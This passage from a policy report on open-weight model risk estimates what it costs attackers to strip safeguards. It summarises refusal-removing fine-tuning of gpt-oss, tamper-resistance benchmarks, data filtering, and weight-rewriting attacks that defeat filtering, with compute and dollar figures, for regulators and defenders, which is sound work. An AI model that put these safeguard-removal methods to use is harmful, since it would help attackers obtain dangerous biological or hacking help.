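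The conversion assumes a price and a speed, and either can easily be wrong. Wei and colleagues took their price from Amazon's cloud service, and large buyers usually pay less, so the last two costs in the table are probably too high. The assumed speed is also too high for small, awkward jobs. On a slower chip, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours to run the gradient-based attack on 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each, compared with little more than a second in the table. Three minutes would still cost less than 25 cents, so the error doesn't matter for an attack this cheap, but an error by the same factor would matter a great deal in a million-dollar budget.

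A rule could state the attacker's budget in FLOP or dollars. Using FLOP makes a test easier to repeat, because the number doesn't depend on rental prices. But dollars describe the attacker better. A gang with $50,000 can buy more computing as prices fall, so a fixed FLOP budget would gradually come to describe a poorer attacker. The regulator could set the budget in dollars, publish an official conversion to FLOP each year, and have developers report both. For served models, it would also need to convert tokens to dollars at the provider's price.

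### What compute leaves out

Even an accurate FLOP count measures only part of an attacker's effort, because data can matter more than the amount of training. The Princeton group improved its agent with just 33 successful practice runs, and an attacker who already had good examples would not have needed compute to produce them. Without the right data, an attacker might make no progress even with a thousand times as much compute.

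Skill affects how much each FLOP achieves. The Princeton agent did better when it took notes on its failures than when it simply tried again. The graph doesn't include the effort of coming up with that idea. Once the idea is published, other attackers can use it without having to come up with it themselves, so a method can become much easier while its FLOP count stays the same.

Time and hardware are also missing. $1 million buys 222,000 chip-hours, which is about 25 years on one chip or nine days on a thousand. An attacker who wanted to finish within a week would need more than 1,300 chips at once, and a cloud company might ask questions before renting that many to an unknown customer. A large model may not fit in one chip's memory, so an attacker with only one chip might be unable to run it, however long they waited. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP may not reflect limits such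 as memory speed, delays, and how far a job can be split between chips.

Some attackers can do most of their work without running the target model. The group developed gradient-based attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then tried them on one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and their success rate levelled off well below 50%. An attacker targeting a served model can therefore do the compute-intensive search on a small open model, out of the provider's sight, and use the provider's service only for the final attempts.

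A developer could record most of these things easily. Next to each point on the curve, the report could give the hours skilled staff worked, the data they used, the number of chips and the time from start to finish. Readers could then distinguish an attack that used 10^19 FLOP and that a student could run in an afternoon from one that used the same compute but took five specialists three months.

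Researchers could test whether FLOP track real effort by giving teams with different skills and budgets the same set of models to attack, and recording the teams' working hours and spending as well as their computing. If the models that need the most FLOP also take the teams longest, compute would be a reasonable stand-in for effort. If every team breaks every model in an hour with the same template, the curves would be nearly useless, even though they are precise. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that their models ranked in almost the same order on a second set of harmful requests, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91. This shows that the method gives stable results, but not that FLOP track effort, because they used the same attacks and the same way of counting on both sets.

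The uncensored models on Hugging Face offer another check. Researchers could measure how much computing it takes to remove the safeguards of several open-weight models, then see how long after each release a working uncensored version appeared. They would have to adjust for popularity, because people modify well-known models sooner. If, after that adjustment, safeguards that took ten times the computing to remove lasted no longer, a regulator would have little reason to give developers credit for the extra computing required.

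## How much a well-funded attacker could add

The Princeton attacker spent $36, but a criminal group or a government could spend a million dollars or more. Before legislators require developers to measure the risk envelope, they need to know whether testers can find its outer edge. OpenAI has come closest to trying. Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and published the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

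### OpenAI's million-dollar attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time. Even $1 million is nearly 28,000 times what the Princeton group allowed. This attacker can collect specialised data and is skilled at reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can train an existing one much further. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so they were probably better at this training than most people with the same budget.

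They trained the model to stop refusing, and refusal rates on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. (They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and they didn't expect a little more training to change that.)

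They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 was important because if the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable, OpenAI could argue that it was below High as well.

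### The biology results

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for practical know-how | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
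| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in experiments whose protocols aren't online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Answer questions about pathogens, virology and molecular biology | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing (no results for the other two) |

The free-response test is the clearest example of what a static evaluation can miss. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the approximate human expert score of 20%. Part of that gain came from the model agreeing to answer, and part came from it getting better at biology.

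The model did worse on questions closer to laboratory work. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had aimed some of the training at that skill.

They also tried using more compute to run the model, by having several copies answer each multiple-choice question independently and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve the scores, possibly because voting can correct random slips but can't supply a fact that every copy lacks. The result fits AISI's suspicion that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

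### The cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training. Its score rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

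Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and neither helped much with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. The retrained one didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general skills of this kind before release, so the attacker had less left to add.

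Training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model didn't help either, and letting gpt-oss choose among several next steps helped only slightly. The remaining option was to attempt each challenge many times. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

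If an attacker can copy the target, 367 attempts would cost about $3,700 at the $10 per run that AISI and Irregular reported for their own tests, so $1 million would cover about 270 targets. If the curve is right, 75% may be a better guide to what this attacker could do than OpenAI's main scores, which allow 12 attempts.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Different baselines could explain why the study's result differs from that of the Princeton experiment, where $36 made a large difference. The Princeton group started from a single attempt by an older model on high-school challenges, and much of its gain came from retries. OpenAI started from a model that had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and it included 12 attempts in its baseline. How much an attacker can add seems to depend less on the budget than on how much room for improvement the developer left.

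The comparisons are biased in both directions. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and may have overstated what gpt-oss would add. For biology, though, it also compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of o3, which doesn't refuse requests and which outsiders can't download. OpenAI used this version to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. Few attackers would fully succeed at this, so the comparison may understate what gpt-oss would add.

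Newer models have also long overtaken o3, which was the oldest of the ten models in the AISI tests by McFadyen and colleagues. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss can still hold, because an old release matters less when there are stronger alternatives. But a developer in 2026 can't reuse the argument, because an open-weight model that only matches the best closed models of its own day might be well above the capability level that OpenAI considered safe in 2025.

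Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

For a regulator, the study's main gap is that it describes only one attacker. It doesn't show whether $10,000 would have bought most of the same improvement. OpenAI could have checked this at little extra cost by testing the model partway through training, when less had been spent. It did publish a graph of one biology score rising during training, but the graph shows training steps rather than cost on the horizontal axis.

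### Lower limits and upper limits

An attack that works proves that the model can be at least that dangerous. An attack that fails proves only that this one failed. If T is the best result that testers find within a budget, and R is the true edge of the envelope at that budget, then

R ≥ T

Another attack can raise T but never lower it. To show that R is below some value, the testers would have to rule out every attack they haven't tried. This is infeasible even for prompts alone, because there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

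The researchers looked for a more practical test, one that would usually overstate what a weaker attacker could do. They took 65 versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had been trained further to try to remove hazardous biological knowledge, a technique called unlearning. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. They then measured its accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

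One of the best versions scored 26% before any attack and 28% after the strongest prompt attack. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks that AISI had kept secret from the people building the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat those for 60 versions. Tampering attacks also needed less computing than the best prompt attacks.

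A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate for an attacker who can only write prompts. The developer of a served model could retrain a private copy and use the result as a rough allowance for undiscovered jailbreaks. That allowance could still be too low, since fine-tuning fell short of the first set of attacks in one of 65 cases and of AISI's attacks in five. On the original Llama model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. All the versions came from the same small model, and most were snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 separate models would.

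Tse and colleagues claim more than this. They write that tampering simulations provide "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. For an attacker who can only write prompts, that is a loose description of a useful tendency. For one who can tamper with the model too, it is wrong, because the result is just another lower limit. In the tests by Che and colleagues, one protected model withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, gaining no more than ten percentage points from each, but the ninth got through. Anyone who had stopped after eight would have called it robust. (The protection had also damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.)

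Developers therefore can't know the maximum risk, even if a law required them to report it. A regulator could instead require them to report the highest result the testers found, what the testers tried and how much they spent, and then add a safety margin. Che and colleagues draw a comparison with buildings, which engineers design to carry several times the expected load. But engineers can base their margin on long records of loads and failures. AI testers have hardly any such records, so for now a regulator would be guessing how large the margin should be.

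There is one real ceiling, but it limits what a release adds and not the total risk. Suppose that an attacker could train an equally good model for C dollars. Free weights then save that attacker at most C, or, in the notation used earlier for marginal risk,

R_old(B + C) ≥ R_new(B)

This limit may be useful when the attacker is a government that can build its own models, but it means very little when the attacker is a gang, because C could be tens of millions of dollars and the gang would also need a team with the right skills.

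### Extrapolating from small budgets

Since million-dollar tests are expensive, a regulator might prefer to run small ones and extend the curve. The formula given earlier for repeated attempts, which Wei and colleagues cite, shows what could go wrong:

success ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Their paper describes b as typically negative, but success rises with the number of attempts, k, only if b is positive. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(−a), so the Princeton agent's starting rate of 58% gives a = 0.545. The two values of b in the table are only illustrative.

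| Attempts (k) | Failure rate if b = 0.3 | Failure rate if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 24% | 16% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 1.7% |

At 1,000 attempts, one curve predicts almost four times as many failures as the other. But Wei and colleagues tested only 1 to 10 attempts (k), and at ten attempts the curves are eight percentage points apart, or about three of the 36 challenges. A different choice of 36 challenges could easily change the score by that much, so results at this scale can't determine b.

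The uncertainty matters more for hard challenges than for easy ones, where the attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, whichever curve is right. If a model solves 5% of a set of tasks on the first attempt, the same two values of b predict success rates of 69% and 91% after 1,000 attempts. A rule that took effect at 80% would apply only if the higher prediction were correct.

The formula is an assumption too. Its success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase, as does that of the different formula OpenAI used for its estimate of 367 attempts. But a model may be unable to do some tasks however often it tries. For example, two curves could both start at 58% and reach 80% after ten attempts, with one approaching 100% and the other a ceiling of 90%. Over those ten attempts, they would never differ by much more than one percentage point. At 1,000 attempts, the failure rate would be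 about 4% on the first curve and about 11% on the second.

A more basic problem with extending the curve is that it describes an attacker who repeats the same attack, and an attacker with $1 million has better options. Prompt refinement already beat plain repetition in the Princeton experiment. Spending the money on new training data, a professional scaffold or a long training run would put the attacker on a different curve, which can't be estimated from the results of retries.

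### Larger budgets and larger models

AISI has tested much larger token budgets on two simulated networks, a corporate one that takes 32 steps to capture and a smaller industrial one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

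Anthropic's Mythos Preview then became the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Months earlier, every model in OpenAI's study had failed on much smaller networks. AISI thinks results would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

These tests cover only the low end of what a well-funded attacker could spend. If Opus 4.6 needed 100 million tokens for its 16 steps, each tenfold increase in the token budget added about six steps. If that rate continued, the model would complete all 32 steps at around 40 billion tokens, which would cost about $8,000 at the price AISI and Irregular reported. This estimate is unreliable because the later steps may be harder and the agent may get stuck. But $8,000 is less than 1% of a $1 million budget, so an attacker with that much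 money could afford to try.

AISI also finds that the computing an agent needs for a task rises in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. This holds both for its own hacking tasks and for software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In another set of AISI's hacking tasks, the model solved about 8% only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A developer who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the model could not do those tasks.

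A better scaffold could also raise the results. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents performed better with scaffolds that tracked their progress and passed parts of the job to other agents. Their own tests used only basic scaffolds, so their scores may understate what a well-funded attacker could get out of gpt-oss.

Model size matters as well. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They multiplied two numbers:

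effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The "safety gap" is how much this product changes when the safeguards are removed. The group, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%.

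If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% of requests, their scores (the share of requests answered multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Guessing inflates the small model's score more, because a model can get a quarter of the questions right by chance. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 0.38 and 0.76, so the large model is about twice as dangerous by this measure. With safeguards in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05. A static evaluation would therefore have found almost no difference between the smallest and the largest, although the gap between scores with and without safeguards widened with size.

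Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 series, but two families of older models can't establish a general rule. Their measure may overstate the danger, because it assumes that a model that knows the harmless facts can answer the dangerous question. It also understates the danger in one respect, because they only removed refusals, while a well-funded attacker would also train the models in new skills. Fine-tuning made answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, which the multiple-choice scores didn't reveal. A method that edited the weights directly caused almost no such decline.

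### How the range grows after release

A released model's envelope can grow even though its weights stay the same. A more efficient training method moves the whole risk-compute curve to the left, so the same result takes less compute. A new kind of method can also raise the top of the curve by getting the model to do something that no amount of compute would have achieved before. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well past its advertised capabilities. They call such hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say researchers don't understand it well for open-weight models.

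Suppose that better methods and cheaper chips together halve the cost of a given improvement every year. (The rate is invented.) After t years, an attacker with a budget of B can do what would have cost

B × 2^t

on the day of release. An attack that cost $1 million at first would cost $125,000 after three years. A developer who wanted a test to hold for two years against attackers with $250,000 would have to run it with $1 million. This is a good reason to test with a larger budget than most present attackers have, and with methods that outsiders don't know yet, as OpenAI did. Some of those methods will probably become public while people are still using the model.

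Newer models could also help attackers improve older ones by writing training examples or better scaffolds. But OpenAI failed to improve gpt-oss with a stronger model's solutions, which suggests that this won't always work.

The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps in AISI's tests came from new models, not from new ways of using GPT-4o, so using it to estimate this growth would give too high a figure. Attackers also switch to newer models. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. An old model's growing range therefore matters mainly while few better models can be downloaded, or if later releases turn out to be much harder to modify.

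### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test whether the results of low-budget attacks can predict those of high-budget ones. Several teams could each attack the same open-weight model with budgets rising tenfold at a time from $100 to $1 million. Before the last run, each team would publish a prediction based on the cheaper ones. This would cost about $1.1 million per team, nearly all of it for the final run. If the predictions held for several models and several kinds of harm, a regulator could extrapolate from cheap tests. If they failed, regulators would have to require expensive tests or admit that nobody knows what the richest attackers could do.

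Using several teams would also show how close each had come to the limit of what an attacker could achieve. The first team's result would probably be near that limit if a second and third team, working independently, barely improved on it, but not if each new team found something much worse. Che and colleagues did this on a small scale when they brought in AISI's secret attacks.

Casper and colleagues call exhaustive tampering tests "computationally prohibitive", since even an ordinary fine-tuning attack involves choices about the data, the training method, and the speed and length of training. Five options for each would make 625 combinations, which would cost $62,500 to test at $100 a run and $625 million at $1 million a run. The lower limit is therefore likely to be least reliable at the top of the range, where testers can afford only a few attempts. Attackers can't try every combination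 either, although one of them may happen to choose one that works well.

Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which attacks a tester must include and which are redundant. Shared tools could help them find out. *TamperBench*, for example, combines a range of tampering attacks with common measures of how harmful and how capable a model is afterwards. A standard set like this could also let developers run the same attacks on rival models as on their own, which OpenAI said it didn't have the capacity to do.

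To measure growth, someone could repeat OpenAI's study on gpt-oss with the same budget and the best methods now available. The weights haven't changed and anyone can download them, so a higher score on the same tests would come from better methods or cheaper computing. Repeating the study every year would give regulators a measured rate to replace the invented one above.

Biology would remain the hardest case. A model that finds errors in written protocols may or may not help a novice in a laboratory, and evaluators can't find out by using more computing power. Researchers would have to compare how far separate groups of novices get in harmless laboratory work with a retrained model, an older model or no model.

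## Whether built-in safeguards can guarantee a minimum cost of attack

Since testers can't establish the most harm a model could do at a given budget, a regulator might instead ask for assurance that making the model dangerous would cost an attacker at least a stated sum. A guaranteed minimum of $100,000 would keep out most lone attackers and many small groups, even if nobody knew what a government could achieve. In the notation of the opening section, the minimum cost is the smallest budget B at which R(A, B, t) reaches the level of harm the regulator cares about.

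Testing alone can't guarantee a minimum cost of attack, because when one attack fails, a different kind might still succeed with fewer resources. A developer would need either a mathematical proof or a safeguard that had resisted capable outside attackers well enough that a regulator was willing to rely on it.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have two main ways to build resistance into the weights. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, or give a finished model extra training meant to make later tampering fail.

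*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen methods that rely on extra training or similar adjustments. Twelve are "anchoring" methods, which aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Some of these simulate a short attack during training and adjust the model until it withstands it. The other three are "self-destruction" methods, which tie harmful behaviour to the model's general abilities, so that an attacker who trains the model to behave harmfully also destroys those abilities.

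All fifteen share a weakness. The developer must choose the protection before release and can prepare only for a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a few steps or makes small changes to the weights. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples.) After release, an attacker can choose to train for more steps than the developer prepared for.

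To see how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defences into four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers, in three passes totalling 3,375 steps. They repeated this with three settings for how much each step changed the model.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. On Llama-3.1, with the largest adjustments, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

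One defence, VAA, held on one model, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. It kept Zephyr's score below 0.07, but the protected model answered only 43% of general questions correctly at release, compared with 66% for the original. In some other runs the attacker ended up with a damaged model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they acknowledge that a longer attack might have broken VAA on Zephyr too.

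Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' claims about their defences and outsiders' results. Developers often say that a model withstands malicious fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the models, the best defences last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Those that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

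Researchers keep proposing new defenses. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates a long attack, records how it changes the weights, and trains the model to stay safe despite those changes. PATCHER can reuse each recorded change several times, which reduces the compute needed for training. Its developers report that it works across model sizes and kinds of attack, but independent researchers have overturned many such reports. Fine-tuning also isn't the only threat. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used simpler, well-known attacks to raise success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

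### Why published scores are hard to compare

A regulator couldn't simply pick the defence with the best published score, because developers don't all use the same tests. *TamperBench* compares how the developers of four well-known defences tested them, using six common measures of safety or general ability. Two of the teams used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but no other measure was used by more than one team.

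*TamperBench* therefore tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against the same nine attacks. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under its worst attack.

A shared test still involves choices that could change the ranking. When the team let the attacker sacrifice 20% of the general score instead of 10%, harmfulness rose further, and it rose sharply for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Increases on StrongREJECT had a correlation of only 0.54 with increases on another measure of harm (1 would be perfect agreement), so the two could easily rank the same defences differently. Results may also not carry over between model families, because the team saw signs that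 training after the initial stage affects tamper resistance in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3.

A rule that gave credit for tamper resistance would have to specify in advance which attacks to test, how many settings to try and how to measure harm.

### Leaving out the hazardous knowledge

The *TamperBench* results concern whether a model still refuses. Filtering is meant instead to leave the model with little dangerous knowledge to offer if it does answer.

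In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. Their strict filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. In a more lenient version, a small language model checked the documents this filter flagged from the last stage of training and cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

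The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To measure hazardous knowledge, the group used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test described in the previous section. It first removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the filtered models scored about 34%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The gap is small partly because the unfiltered model itself scored low, while Llama 3.1, at a similar size, scored 65%.

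O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack, which used more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that uses extra training to scramble how a model processes harmful topics.

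O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data resists attack better because training a finished model rarely removes what it knows. Such training tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour over the old knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can remove that layer. If the subject was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the computing is cheap. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as running a model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight:

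FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, this comes to about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly the same as in the Princeton experiment. The table uses the report's earlier rate of about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for $4.50.

| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 300 steps of the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model | 10 million | 4 × 10^17 | $1.30 |
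| The whole attack | 305 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | $40 |
| The same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters | 305 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | $400 |
| Training the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | $70,000 |

The real attack was less efficient, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $150 at the same hourly price. Either way, the improvement over earlier defences is large in relative terms but adds very little to the dollar cost of an attack. A trained-in defence that lasts for 300 steps of this size raises the attacker's costs by little more than a dollar.

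The filtered models withstood the attack, so breaking them with an attack of this kind may cost much more than $150. But nobody has shown how much more, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can train for 100 steps can almost certainly train for thousands.

The last row of the table sets an upper limit on what any safeguard can guarantee, because an attacker could instead train an equally capable model without the filter, or download one if somebody has published it. In this case anyone can download one, because the group released its unfiltered model for other researchers to study.

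O'Brien and colleagues expect training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The datasets and tests for WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, so they suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than the fairly harmless stand-ins in WMDP. The argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into a dataset relates to the success of the attack. As with modified models, once somebody publishes a dataset, later attackers pay only for the computing.

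### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then let the models being tested read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even though the summary contained the answer, so the two safeguards protect against different attacks. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked.

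Giving a filtered model a search engine may be less serious than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can find the right document can read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain a worse assistant even with a search engine, but Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this in large models.

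Filtering training data also seems to work for some dangers and not others. O'Brien and colleagues think it can remove specific facts, because a model learns these from a small share of its training documents. It doesn't reliably remove general tendencies, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. They attacked a small model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model. Some prompts worked better against it than against the unfiltered model.

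Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering could separate the two. The evidence for testing at several budgets is also strongest for cyberattacks, so filtering may help least where a regulator would most want a guarantee. Results differ even within biology, where Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

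### Why missing information proves little

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if a developer could show that a model contained no hazardous information, this would not guarantee that an attacker would need a long time to put it back.

They define a certificate as a number of training steps that an attack is guaranteed to need. If τ(A) is the number of steps that attack A takes to succeed, a certificate of N steps for that attack alone requires

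N ≤ τ(A)

A certificate for a family of attacks has to hold for the fastest of them:

N ≤ the smallest τ(A) for any attack A in the family

Tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues provide evidence about particular attacks. A law would need a guarantee that covers a whole family of attacks, because attackers can choose their method.

Rosati and colleagues measure information by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a filter removes every document in a hazardous collection, and nothing else in training depends on that collection, the mutual information between the documents and the finished weights is zero. Their counterexample to guarantees based on zero mutual information is a model with a single weight, a, that outputs a × x. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a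 = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the right answer. A single training step of the right size sets a to 1, and the model is then correct every time. A certificate based only on the absence of information therefore cannot guarantee that an attack will take more than one training step.

They also argue that the same model can be written with many different sets of weights. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. The pairs 2 and 3 and 12 and 0.5 both give 6, so the two versions contain the same information. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first pair and about 144 for the second, so the second version learns about eleven times as fast. Large language models allow similar changes, and an attacker can make them with little compute before fine-tuning. A certificate that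 doesn't depend on how the weights are written therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning version the attacker can reach.

The proof covers only certificates that rest on mutual information alone, and it counts training steps, not dollars. Its calculation of how rewriting the weights changes the speed of learning applies only to the simplest training method, and other methods need their own analysis. The single-weight model is contrived, so it doesn't show that real filtered models recover quickly. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can still slow an attack, but that a guarantee needs further assumptions about how the attacked model learns.

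They also took the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, fine-tuned them on 1,172 WMDP questions in 293 steps, and tested them on 100 other questions.

| Model | Weights | Correct on the 100 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 60% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 43% |
| Filtered | As released | 45% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 54% |

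Rewriting the weights closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and could also make the unfiltered one look more resistant. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. They later limit this to "these runs and budget", which is closer to what the experiment can support.

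The attack was much shorter than the original one and used quiz questions instead of scientific text. The questions also came from the full WMDP set, including the 405 that models can answer from the options alone, so the models may partly have learned to guess better. To find out how much of the original resistance is real, researchers would have to rewrite the filtered model's weights and repeat the 10,000-step attack.

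### What a usable certificate would have to state

A developer could still offer a limited certificate, provided that it stated its conditions precisely enough for someone else to check:

- **The model:** the exact weights, and whether the claim holds for every model trained in the same way or only for this one.
- **Success:** the harmful task, the score that counts as a successful attack, and how much general ability the attacker may sacrifice.
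- **The attacks:** which weights the attacker may change and by what training methods, and whether the attacker may rewrite the weights first, use attacks without fine-tuning or supply documents at run time.
- **The cost:** the minimum in dollars and FLOP, including preparation and failed attempts, with the price of data listed separately and a note of whether the data is already public.
- **The evidence:** a proof with its assumptions, or a list of the attacks that failed, who ran them, and how an unprotected model did under the same attacks.
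- **The date:** when the claim expires, since methods improve and prices fall.

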